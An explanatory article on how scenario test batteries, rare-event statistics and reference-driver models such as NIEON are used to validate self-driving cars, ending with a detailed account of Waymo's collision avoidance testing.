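# Rare-scenario test batteries for self-driving cars and the decision to deploy

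## What a scenario test battery is and what it is for

A scenario test battery is a maintained set of traffic situations for testing self-driving cars, with a rule for scoring the car's response to each and a passing score. Developers build these batteries mainly for events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on the road, such as a wrong-way driver at night or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. They run the situations in simulation, on closed tracks and sometimes in traffic, and the results are one factor in deciding whether to let a car drive with no human at the wheel. A battery includes only situations that someone has recorded or imagined, and the car will meet others on the road. Much of the dispute over these tests is about how far a good score is evidence that the car will handle situations outside the battery.

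### Level 4 driving and its weak points

A car with driver assistance may steer and brake, but the human still drives. Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers such systems, the driver remains responsible and must watch the road at all times. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task continuously. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out the standard levels of automation, reserves the term for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without relying on a human if a component fails or the weather worsens.

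Waymo's October 2017 safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*, explains why the company, which began as Google's self-driving car project, moved away from Level 3 automation. Its engineers tested a Level 3 system on freeways in 2012 and found that drivers trusted it too much, and watched the road too little, to take control safely. A Level 4 system can't rely on a driver to take over or catch its mistakes, so its tests have to cover the whole driving task, including the decision to stop.

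The car does all this only inside its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its developers designed it. An ODD can be as small as one fixed route driven slowly in daylight. Waymo aimed for whole cities, by day and night, in up to moderate rain. The ODD also limits what the battery needs to cover. A fleet that stays in Phoenix needs tests in dust and extreme heat, but not yet in snow.

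A self-driving car's software works in stages. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their speed and heading. Prediction works out the paths that each of them might take, and planning chooses the car's own path and speed. Waymo staged odd events on its test track, including a skateboarder lying flat on the board, and a car could fail at any stage in that scenario. Perception might classify the skateboarder as debris. Even if it correctly detects a person, prediction might assume walking pace, and planning might leave too little room even with a correct forecast. Early errors also affect later stages, since the planner works only with the objects that perception has detected.

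### From a sentence to a runnable test

A scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), a scenario becomes a test case once it has pass/fail criteria. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes three levels of detail, because experts discussing hazards need scenarios in ordinary language, while a simulator needs a number for every variable. A functional scenario describes the events in words, a logical scenario replaces the words with variables and a range for each, and a concrete scenario gives each variable a single value.

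For a car cutting in, the functional scenario is one sentence: on a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves into the automated car's lane, a short way ahead. The logical scenario requires someone to choose variables and give each a range. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, mainly uses the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. Plausible ranges would be 20 to 60 km/h for the automated car, 10 to 50 km/h for the other car, 5 to 40 metres for the gap and 0.5 to 1.8 metres per second for the sideways speed. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, such as the automated car at 60 km/h and the other at 40 km/h, with a gap of 15 metres and a sideways speed of 1 metre per second.

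The regulation also supplies a pass mark. The system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human would avoid, and one of two driver models in its annex defines that human as follows:

- The driver notices the cut-in once the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
- There is danger if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is under 2 seconds.
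- Braking starts 0.75 seconds after that judgement and builds over another 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, a hard stop.

In the example, the gap between the cars closes at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. The model driver has judged the risk about 0.8 seconds after the cut-in begins, when the gap is 10.7 metres and the time to collision is 1.9 seconds. The driver starts braking with 6.5 metres left and matches the other car's speed with about 3 metres to spare, so an ADS that crashed here would fail. If the starting gap were 10 metres and everything else stayed the same, the model driver would hit the other car. The collision would then count as unpreventable, and an ADS could crash in the same way without failing.

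Ten values for each of those four variables give 10,000 concrete scenarios, and adding road friction at the same resolution gives 100,000, so testers run only a sample. Maqbool and Roßmann (2023), in *Finding Needles in Haystack*, held the tested car at 60 km/h, varied three quantities of a cut-in, and started from a grid of 64 simulations. They then used an optimisation routine to find further values likely to bring the time to collision below one second. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (2023) instead divides each variable's range into sub-ranges and covers interactions between them rather than every full combination. Four variables with three sub-ranges each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of sub-ranges from different variables.

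The choice of variables used to describe a scenario can matter as much as the choice of their values. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) took drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways and selected 362 cut-ins by a slower car at close range. None had come near to a collision, so they re-ran each one with ten starting gaps, from 2 seconds of travel down to 0.2, for 3,620 simulations. Four models of an attentive driver crashed in between 266 and 538 of them, so the pass mark varies by a factor of two depending on the model. They then replaced the recorded movements with simplified ones. When the other car changed lane instantly, the simulations generally produced many failures that had not occurred with the recorded movements. When they described a braking car ahead roughly as the regulation does, by its first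 speed, last speed and average braking, the simplified simulations missed many real-movement failures in most comparisons, which is the more worrying error in a safety test.

Recordings also miss extreme cases. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) extracted 136 cut-ins and 38 braking scenarios from German motorway data to match the UN regulation. The hardest braking by a car ahead was 3.3 metres per second squared, but the regulation specifies 6. Someone therefore has to decide how far the range of test values should extend beyond the data.

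### Where the lists came from

The practice has origins in the United States and Germany. In 2017, Waymo published two lists. One held 28 behavioural competencies that the US Department of Transportation had recommended, such as merging, handling roundabouts and yielding to emergency vehicles, plus 19 of Waymo's own, such as dealing with animals, school buses and faded lane markings. The other held crash scenarios, drawn partly from 37 pre-crash situations compiled by the US road safety agency, NHTSA. In Germany, the publicly funded PEGASUS project worked on motorway automation. Menzel and colleagues, who credit discussions with its members, started from the premise that proving safety by distance driven costs too much at higher levels of automation. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, date the formal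 method to PEGASUS in 2019. A successor project, VVM, addressed Levels 4 and 5. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, trace OpenSCENARIO, now the common file format for scenarios, to PEGASUS and a sister project.

### Corner cases

Most entries on the 2017 lists are everyday skills and common crashes. Four crash types, led by rear-end collisions, made up 84% of the total in the NHTSA figures that Waymo used. The long tail is the very many other kinds of situation that are each rare but together come up often. A corner case, or edge case, is one situation from that tail that the system may fail to handle. Rarity is relative to the fleet, since a few thousand cars can meet every week what one driver meets once in a lifetime. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) cites a definition of a rare situation as one that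 nobody documented during design but that comes up often enough in a fully deployed fleet to be a problem.

Some scenarios involve a rare object, like the people Waymo had jump out of canvas bags and portable toilets at the roadside. In others, an ordinary object behaves in a rare way, like a car coming the wrong way or a watering truck doing 3 mph on a 45 mph road. Conditions can also be rare, such as a sudden snowstorm or a power cut that darkens the traffic lights. Rare combinations of ordinary things are the hardest to list. An unprotected left turn, a large truck blocking the view and a short green light are each routine, but together they leave little time to see a gap and use it.

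Researchers also classify corner cases in other ways. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) orders them by how hard they are to detect, from dead pixels in a camera up to events that only a sequence of images reveals. Familiar things in the wrong place or number, such as a tree in the middle of the street or a crowd of demonstrators, fall in between. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines corner cases partly by whether the system's training data included anything similar. On that view, what counts as a corner case varies by system and over time, so a hard battery can become routine once developers have trained on similar material.

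### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm from a system in which nothing has broken. For example, a camera that works to specification may still miss a white trailer against a bright sky. Faults, such as a broken sensor, fall under an older car safety standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to a hazard.

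| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A battery can confirm that new software still copes | A battery can reproduce the failure and check a repair |
| **Unknown** | No test exists, and no harm follows | No test exists, and the car meets the situation first on the road |

Developers work on the known hazards by changing the system or narrowing its operational design domain (ODD), and they have to argue that the unknown hazards are few enough to accept. A fixed battery tests only known scenarios. Sampling new values from a logical scenario goes somewhat further, because a familiar cut-in may be dangerous at a combination of speed and gap that nobody had identified, but sampling cut-ins will never produce a mattress falling off a lorry. A rising score can also mislead, because each repaired failure turns a known hazardous scenario into a known safe one and may leave as many unknown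 hazards as before. New entries have to come from outside the battery, mostly from driving.

### Where a scenario runs, and what depends on the result

The cheapest test replays a log, the recording of a real drive. In open-loop testing, the software receives the recording and proposes a path, which testers score against what happened. Its proposals don't change what it receives next. In closed-loop testing, the car's actions do change what follows, so a late reaction shrinks the gap and a small steering error can grow. Neurohr and colleagues found that the term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous. It can mean a complete sequence of scenes or only a starting scene from which models of the road users take over. Closed-loop testing needs the second meaning. Some replays fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing, with the tested car moving freely while everyone else follows the recorded tracks.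 If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind may run into it.

In synthetic simulation, models generate the behaviour of other road users, and engineers can create situations that no driving log contains. Waymo rebuilt a left turn at a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona, then varied the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the lights and added joggers zigzagging across the street. In 2017 its simulator covered up to eight million miles a day. The results depend on how well the models imitate sensors and people. UN News (2026) reports that the global rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria. A test track has real tyres, sensors and light but allows far fewer runs. Public roads offer fully real conditions, but engineers can't produce rare events there on demand. Waymo estimated that some of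 the situations it staged might take hundreds of thousands of miles of driving to encounter.

Developers use these tests most often to decide whether to release new software. A change that improves driving at roundabouts may worsen it at railway crossings, so developers re-run old scenarios along with new ones. In 2017, Waymo tested changes in simulation, then on a few cars on the track, then on a set route on public roads, before releasing them to the whole fleet. Developers also change the battery when they enter a new city or type of road. For example, California and Texas have different rules for turning right across a bike lane, and Waymo's cars first encountered horizontal traffic signals in Austin.

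Removing the human driver is the most serious of these decisions, because during testing a trained person could still take the wheel. Developers therefore add road data and a structured safety argument, called the safety case, to the scenario results. Regulators have also looked beyond test results. According to a session report on the regulatory site GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the draft rules for driverless systems rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

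## The statistics of rare events: why easy driving is mastered first

In principle, developers could skip the scenarios and drive enough miles to compare their fleet's death rate with that of human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculates how many miles that would take.

### Miles without a death

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, or about one per 92 million miles. Suppose a test fleet has the same small chance λ of a death in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. The chance that it drives n miles with no death is (1 − λ)^n, or about e^(−λn) when λ is small. Testers want a fleet no safer than human drivers to have at most a 5% chance of finishing without a death, so they set e^(−λn) equal to 0.05. That gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so n is about 3/λ. Statisticians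 call this the rule of three, because after n trials with no event, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/n. At the human death rate, n is about 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would need five months.

The 95% means that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, not that a fleet that does so is 95% likely to be as safe as human drivers. Safer fleets could fail too. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

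Showing an improvement takes far more driving, because testers have to tell two small rates apart. If λₕ is the human rate and λ the fleet's, the required distance is λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λₕ − λ))². The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring an improvement at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fleet that is 20% safer, the distance is 11.3 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars 518 years and involve about 99 deaths. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for the same improvement, but at that distance testers would miss a real 20% improvement half the time. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to show, and a halved death rate one to two billion.

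| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

Developers can therefore measure crash and injury rates long before they can measure death rates. Even these distances are optimistic. The human death rate changes over time and has fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) points out that developers also change their software during a test campaign and may drive mostly easy miles. The formulas also assume that failures occur at random, but Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) note that some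 are neither random nor independent. A software flaw can recur in every car that runs the same version whenever the conditions that trigger it recur.

### An illustration with 10,000 hazards

A death count treats all miles alike. Counting kinds of hazard better explains why a developer learns much from the early miles and little from later ones. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

Suppose a new car can't handle 10,000 types of hazard, and the fleet meets each type on average once in 10 million miles. Together they produce a surprise every 1,000 miles. Suppose also that engineers fix each type perfectly the first time it turns up. The chance that a given type hasn't turned up after m miles is e^(−m/10,000,000). After 10 million miles that chance is e^(−1), or 37%, so about 3,679 types remain and one of them comes up every 2,718 miles. The distance between surprises has less than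 tripled, although the fleet has driven far enough to meet each type once on average. After 20 million miles, 14% of types remain and a surprise comes every 7,389 miles. Each further 10 million miles multiplies the distance by 2.7 again, and by 100 million miles probably no types remain.

Real hazards differ enormously in frequency. Double-parked vans appear daily in most cities. At the other extreme, the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls stop signs at naval air stations where drivers have to give way to fighter jets. Suppose the frequency of the kth most common type is proportional to 1/k², so that the second most common type comes up a quarter as often as the most common, the tenth a hundredth as often, and so on without end. If the total stays at one surprise per 1,000 miles, the most common type turns up every 1,645 miles on average,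 the hundredth every 16 million and the thousandth every 1.6 billion.

After m miles, the fleet has met most of the types that come up more than once, on average, in that distance. If the most common type has a rate of c per mile, these are roughly the √(cm) most common types. The rates of all the rest add up to about √(c/m), or ½√(πc/m) by a more exact sum. The unseen share therefore shrinks only as 1/√m.

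| Miles driven, with every surprise fixed | Miles per surprise, equal frequencies | Miles per surprise, frequencies falling as 1/k² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 2,718 | 145,000 |
| 20 million | 7,389 | 205,000 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 458,000 |
| 1 billion | Practically no surprises left | 1.45 million |

When some hazards are more common than others, the first 10 million miles of driving make surprises 145 times rarer, because the common hazards come up early. Making surprises ten times rarer again takes a hundred times as much driving, or 1 billion miles in total, and the next tenfold reduction takes 100 billion.

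How much unseen hazards matter depends on how often they kill. If one in a hundred killed someone, the death rate from unseen hazards would fall to the human level after about 400 million miles. If one in ten did, it would take about 40 billion miles. Unseen hazards are also only part of the risk, since most crashes in the records of driverless fleets happen in ordinary conditions.

There is little evidence on the true shape of the curve. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a slightly modified power law, a curve of the same family as 1/k², fits the tail of risky driving behaviour in both human and automated-vehicle data from several continents. This is evidence of how often driving becomes very risky, but only indirect evidence of how many kinds of hazard there are.

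### From highways in 1995 to city streets in 2020

The field's history fits this pattern. In 1995, two Carnegie Mellon University researchers crossed the United States in Navlab 5, a minivan in which a computer did the steering for 98% of the 2,849 miles, mostly on highways. But the share of miles driven by computer can make a car seem more reliable than it is. A car that needed a human for a tenth of a mile once every 1,000 miles would drive 99.99% of the distance itself, yet it would need human help about 92,000 times in the distance that human drivers cover per death.

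*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that a Waymo car made the first trip on public roads with no human driver twenty years later, in Austin, Texas, in 2015. By early 2020 the company was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, but 90% to 95% of them still had a person behind the wheel. It opened its driverless service to the general public there in October 2020. Its operational design domain (ODD) included roads with speed limits up to 45 mph and excluded heavy rain and dust storms. These limits removed many hazards that the cars would otherwise have had to handle.

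Between January 2019 and September 2020, Waymo's cars drove 65,000 miles around Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel and no deaths. By the rule of three, that puts the death rate below about 4,600 per 100 million miles. This upper limit is more than 4,000 times the human rate, so the decision to open the service had to rest on other evidence.

The long tail is only one reason for the 25-year gap. Sensors and computers also improved enormously over that period, and the Navlab computer only steered, while the researchers worked the accelerator and brake.

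### Estimating the share of hazards nobody has met

Developers can estimate how often their cars will meet new types of hazard, even though they can't list those types in advance. The method goes back to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives the usual form, which is the number of types that appear exactly once in a sample divided by the size of the sample. If a fleet logs 5,000 encounters with hazards, and 200 types appear once each, an estimated 4% of future encounters will involve a type that isn't in the log.

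This works because an encounter whose type appears only once in the log would have been new to a fleet that had logged all the others. That is true of 200 of the 5,000 encounters, or 4%, so the next encounter on the road should be new to the fleet about 4% of the time. In the illustration with equal frequencies, 10 million miles produce about 10,000 encounters, and 3,679 types come up exactly once, so the estimate is 37%, which matches the true unseen share. With frequencies falling as 1/k², the fleet has met about 138 types, half of them only once, and the estimate is 0.7%, which is also correct.

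The estimate isn't reliable for every distribution. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that its accuracy depends on assumptions about how the frequencies fall. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that, for power laws, the error shrinks slowly and hardly any other method could do better. For frequencies falling as 1/k², the relative error shrinks as the fourth root of the sample size, so cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many encounters. The sample must also come from the roads where the cars will drive, so a log from Phoenix gives no estimate for Boston in the snow.

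The answer also depends on what counts as a type. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included no rain or construction zones. A log with a single entry for "pedestrian" would have hidden that gap. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied the effect in data from wearable motion sensors, extending the Good-Turing idea from types that never appear in the data to types that appear too few times to learn from. Splitting 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 types and increased the poorly covered share of the data. With a still finer split, about 95% of the data fell into types with fewer than five examples.

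Finer categories also require more data for a complete list. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort 14,058 three-second recordings of German motorway traffic into categories. They then calculated how many scenarios a collection needs for 95% confidence that it contains every known category and one more of a given frequency. For an extra category that makes up one scenario in 100,000, the collection needs about 300,000 scenarios, as the rule of three predicts. That is over 20 times what they had. For one in 1,000, the number needed rose from 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories to 35,773 with 253, because the finer sorting had created new rare categories.

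### Why rarity also slows learning

Most self-driving software relies on neural networks, which need examples. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the exact shape of the tail matters less than the fact that dangerous situations are both very rare and dependent on a vast number of variables, such as the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby.

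A network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one should change the network's parameters, and applies the average change. Suppose that only dangerous situations contain useful information about avoiding crashes, and that they make up one example in a million. With batches of 1,000, about 999 in 1,000 batches contain no dangerous example. The changes from ordinary examples cancel out over many batches, but within any one batch they add noise, which causes most of the change in the network.

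Liu and Feng show that if dangerous examples make up a share p of the data, the variance of the calculated change to the program's parameters is at least 1/p times what it would be if the program left out the contributions of ordinary examples. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large. They call the growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, where one in a million counts as 6 and one in ten million as 7. The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that dangerous examples don't produce unusually large changes. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold best at the start of training, when the parameters are still close to random.

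In perception data, common examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, but the standard methods for rebalancing training data usually handle only ratios below a thousand to one. The shortage gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car gets into fewer dangerous situations it can learn from. Testing has the same shortage, so simulation engineers use importance sampling, which makes rare events frequent in the simulation and then corrects the results for the added frequency.

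Liu and Feng propose training mainly on the rare events, which reduces the noise but requires someone to identify them first. They also suggest making dangerous situations less frequent, through defensive driving or roadside sensors that extend the car's view. Finally, they hope for systems that generalise better from what they have learned.

### Fixing surprises one at a time

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, objected to relying on repairs because there may be too many types of surprise to fix. The talk gave two examples in which a car has a dangerous surprise once every million miles and its developer tests for 1 billion miles. In the first, there are 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The testers see each type about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 types, each occurring once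 in 100 billion miles. The testers again see about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different types. Fixing them all leaves 99% of the types unfixed, and the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Before any repairs, the two cars would have the same failure rate. Their Good-Turing estimates would differ, because in the second example almost every type in the log appears only once. From that estimate, the developer could see that testing had barely begun, but not which types were missing.

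Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that test-driving a car and fixing each failure may never make it acceptably safe. Koopman and Wagner add that a developer may be unable to afford to search for enough unknown hazards, even when all the evidence on known ones supports release. They consider events that each occur once in 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as before, a fleet that collected 100 million miles of data would miss 37% of these events, and the missed events could together be common. Koopman and colleagues also warn that, after a repair, the software may still fail in a situation only slightly different from the one tested.

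The reply is that a car doesn't have to meet every type of hazard if it can generalise. Koopman's arithmetic counts each type separately, as if fixing one did nothing for the others. Suppose that in the example with 100,000 types, each fix also covers 999 related ones. There are then only 100 families of hazard, each turning up once in 100 million miles, which is the same as the easy case. If each fix covers only 99 related types, there are 1,000 families. A billion miles of testing would leave 37% of them unseen, and the car would meet one of these every 2.7 million miles. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many related types each fix covers.

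Human drivers can generalize well from limited experience. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. At roughly 12,000 miles a year, the American average implied by Schwall and colleagues' figures, a driver covers about 600,000 miles in fifty years. That is under 1% of the distance that human drivers cover per death, so people must get through many hazards they have never met. Liu and Feng see promise in models trained on large amounts of text and images, which can reason about unfamiliar scenes but sometimes make confident errors.

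Koopman is more doubtful, because small details of context can change what the car should do. A person resting a hand on the post of a stop sign looks much like a road worker holding one up, and a training set will contain many people, poles and stop signs. But the car should stop at the fixed sign and go when the way is clear, whereas with the road worker it has to wait until the sign turns to "slow". Koopman also argues that extra training sometimes fails to correct a known mistake, possibly because it is hard to tell which new data would change the behaviour of a system that learns the whole task at once.

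A car might manage with the more modest ability to notice that something is odd and slow down. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and braked because something looked wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that ran across his path and was too thin to see. Robotaxi companies rely on this kind of caution when their cars ask a remote human assistant for help. But Koopman thinks the car may not ask, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they haven't trained for.

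Developers can measure some of this directly by excluding whole types of hazards from training and then testing on them. The results are informative only as long as those hazards stay out of training.

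## A developer's battery in full: Waymo's collision avoidance tests

The most detailed published account of a battery for a Level 4 car is Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). It describes the tests the company ran before it removed the human driver from its cars in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. All six authors worked for Waymo, and their figures apply to the cars and software of 2022. SAE International reissued the paper in April 2026, and in June Waymo announced a new model of the human driver it compares its cars with.

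In every test in the battery, someone else does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to brake or swerve at once. That person is the initiator and the car is the responder, regardless of who is at fault. The battery doesn't cover broken sensors or other malfunctions.

### Listing the conflicts

Engineers begin with a scenario description language, a fixed vocabulary for traffic conflicts. It has terms for the kinds of road user, where each starts and ends, what manoeuvre each makes, and the signals and road layout. They combine the terms into a long list of functional scenarios and remove those that can't occur. If the operational design domain (ODD) excludes unprotected left turns, they drop every scenario in which the car makes one. They also drop any in which two vehicles come from opposite directions and both turn right, because their paths never meet. Then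 they add what they call salient factors, such as a blocked view, a steep hill or a low sun.

Waymo checks the list against human crashes, assuming that people will make the same mistakes around driverless cars as they do around each other. National databases of fatal and police-reported crashes help to confirm that the list covers every known type of crash. But those records contain little about the seconds before impact, and some kinds of crash often go unreported. Waymo therefore gets realistic speeds and braking from naturalistic driving studies, which record people's everyday driving with cameras and other sensors, and from dashcam footage and its own fleet's recordings.

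Road testing supplies more scenarios. When a test driver takes over from the car, engineers simulate what would have happened if the driver had not. If the simulation produces a conflict that the battery lacks, they add a set of scenarios based on it.

The engineers can't run every concrete scenario, so they choose representative ones. For a car pulling out of a driveway, they put Waymo's car in the nearest lane and vary the speeds and the parked vehicles that block its view. They don't vary whether the road has three lanes or five, because that is unlikely to change the outcome. Kusano and colleagues estimate that covering every appearance of each object might make the battery hundreds to thousands of times larger. Waymo tests separately how well the perception system recognises different kinds of object, and relies on those results to assume that one van can stand for others. A weakness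 like the trouble with yellow clothing that Koopman's team found would therefore have to show up in the perception tests.

Most of the San Francisco scenarios began on a test track. Staff act out the conflict with real vehicles at a safe distance while the sensors record it, and engineers then change the positions or speeds in the recording until the situation requires an emergency response. Mannequins replace people where the risk is too high. Engineers generate the sensor data artificially for high speeds and for light rail trains, which the track doesn't have. They then run the software through every scenario in simulation and repeat a small sample on the track as a check. Waymo says it can run thousands of scenarios in hours.

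### From Chandler to San Francisco

For a new city, engineers start from the battery for an earlier one. Waymo already had a driverless service around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, where it used roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. The new service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix kept to roads with limits up to 30 mph and had no roundabouts, so the engineers could leave out scenarios specific to faster roads and roundabouts. They kept a core of situations that occur anywhere, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a driver ignoring a stop sign. They also had to account for light rail tracks at junctions, which the Chandler service never crossed.

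The less obvious gaps were harder to find because the battery covers emergencies that are very rare even in test driving. The engineers instead measured factors that make such emergencies more likely, and wrote new scenarios where the core set had few.

| What Waymo measured | Dense city areas compared with Chandler | Scenarios added |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 8 to 9 times more | Several kinds, including those below |
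| More than 20 pedestrians within 10 seconds | 50 times likelier in San Francisco | Someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path |
| Scooters and skateboards within 3 metres at over 5 metres per second | 17 times more frequent | A rider suddenly leaves a pedestrian crossing, or comes the wrong way along the road |
| Street parking | 34% more | Someone appears from behind a double-parked vehicle, or jumps from the back of a delivery truck |

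The engineers made a family of tests from each new functional scenario. They placed the crowd at a junction or in the middle of a block, had Waymo's car go straight or turn, and sent out one person or a group. In one scooter scenario, they parked a pickup truck near the junction to hide the rider. Because the ODD included light fog, they ran the whole battery a second time with simulated fog.

This method is good at finding hazards that become more common in a denser city, but it depends on someone thinking of the right thing to measure. It would miss a hazard that no one connected with crowds, scooters or parking.

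### The attentive driver who sets the pass mark

The car has to do at least as well as a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for non-impaired with eyes on the conflict. NIEON is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. All real drivers look away at times, so no human driver sustains its level of performance. One part of the model determines when NIEON responds, and the other determines how it brakes and steers.

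The UN regulation's model driver brakes after a fixed delay. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that no fixed delay fits real traffic. In experiments where a car ahead brakes, average response times range from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars explains 88% of the variation between studies. The point from which to measure the response time is also often unclear. A driver on a main road may watch a car approach on a side road for several seconds, expecting it to give way, and has no reason to respond until it fails to slow down.

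Their model starts the clock at the moment of surprise. The driver expects one thing, evidence builds up that something else is happening, and the driver acts once the evidence is strong enough. For each scenario, a person following written rules marks when the surprising evidence begins, T₁, and when its build-up ends, T₂. The response time is then

response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁),

where a and b come from real crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers had their eyes on the road. If the car ahead brakes hard, the build-up is short and NIEON responds quickly. A slowly developing conflict gives a later response. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* notes that traditional methods tend to make humans seem too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones. A pass mark with that error would be too lenient in the sudden cases.

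*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* describes NIEON's braking and steering, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues modelled on drivers in real emergencies. NIEON reaches its maximum braking of 8.3 metres per second squared, or 0.85 g, in under 0.3 seconds. It brakes harder than the UN regulation's model driver and reaches full braking in less than half the time. The simulator also gives NIEON three attempts at each scenario, braking in a straight line, while swerving left and while swerving right, and counts only the best outcome. A human driver would have to choose one without knowing how the others would turn out, so the standard is harder to meet.

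Waymo sets the difficulty by choosing the value of a. It uses a smaller value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, which makes NIEON respond faster, because people outside a vehicle are more likely to be badly hurt. Kusano and colleagues give neither value, and small differences matter. At 30 mph, a car covers 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second. If NIEON stopped just short of a pedestrian, a driver who braked the same way a tenth of a second later would hit that person at about 11 mph.

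Having people mark T₁ and T₂ also takes time and judgement. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which needs no human marking. Waymo developed it with the Delft University of Technology and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. ReD simulates a driver who keeps revising an estimate of what others will do and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. The simulated driver can also slow down before an emergency develops. The approach comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to keep surprise low.

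Such models still differ from people in some ways. For example, when another vehicle moves sideways into the driver's path, the model in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) steers slightly later than people do and brakes slightly earlier. A test that used this model as its pass mark would be slightly too lenient on steering and slightly too strict on braking.

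### How the car passes

The battery counts two kinds of event. A collision is any contact with another road user, except contact only with the rear two-thirds of Waymo's car or contact while the car is stationary. A serious injury event is a collision in which the probability of an injury of level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical scale, meets a set threshold. An injury model calculates that probability from the speed and direction of the impact. The threshold is 5% for a collision between two vehicles, 10% for a cyclist, a motorcyclist or an adult pedestrian, and 1.5% for a child pedestrian. The threshold for children is lower because the model doesn't account for age and could underestimate the harm to a child.

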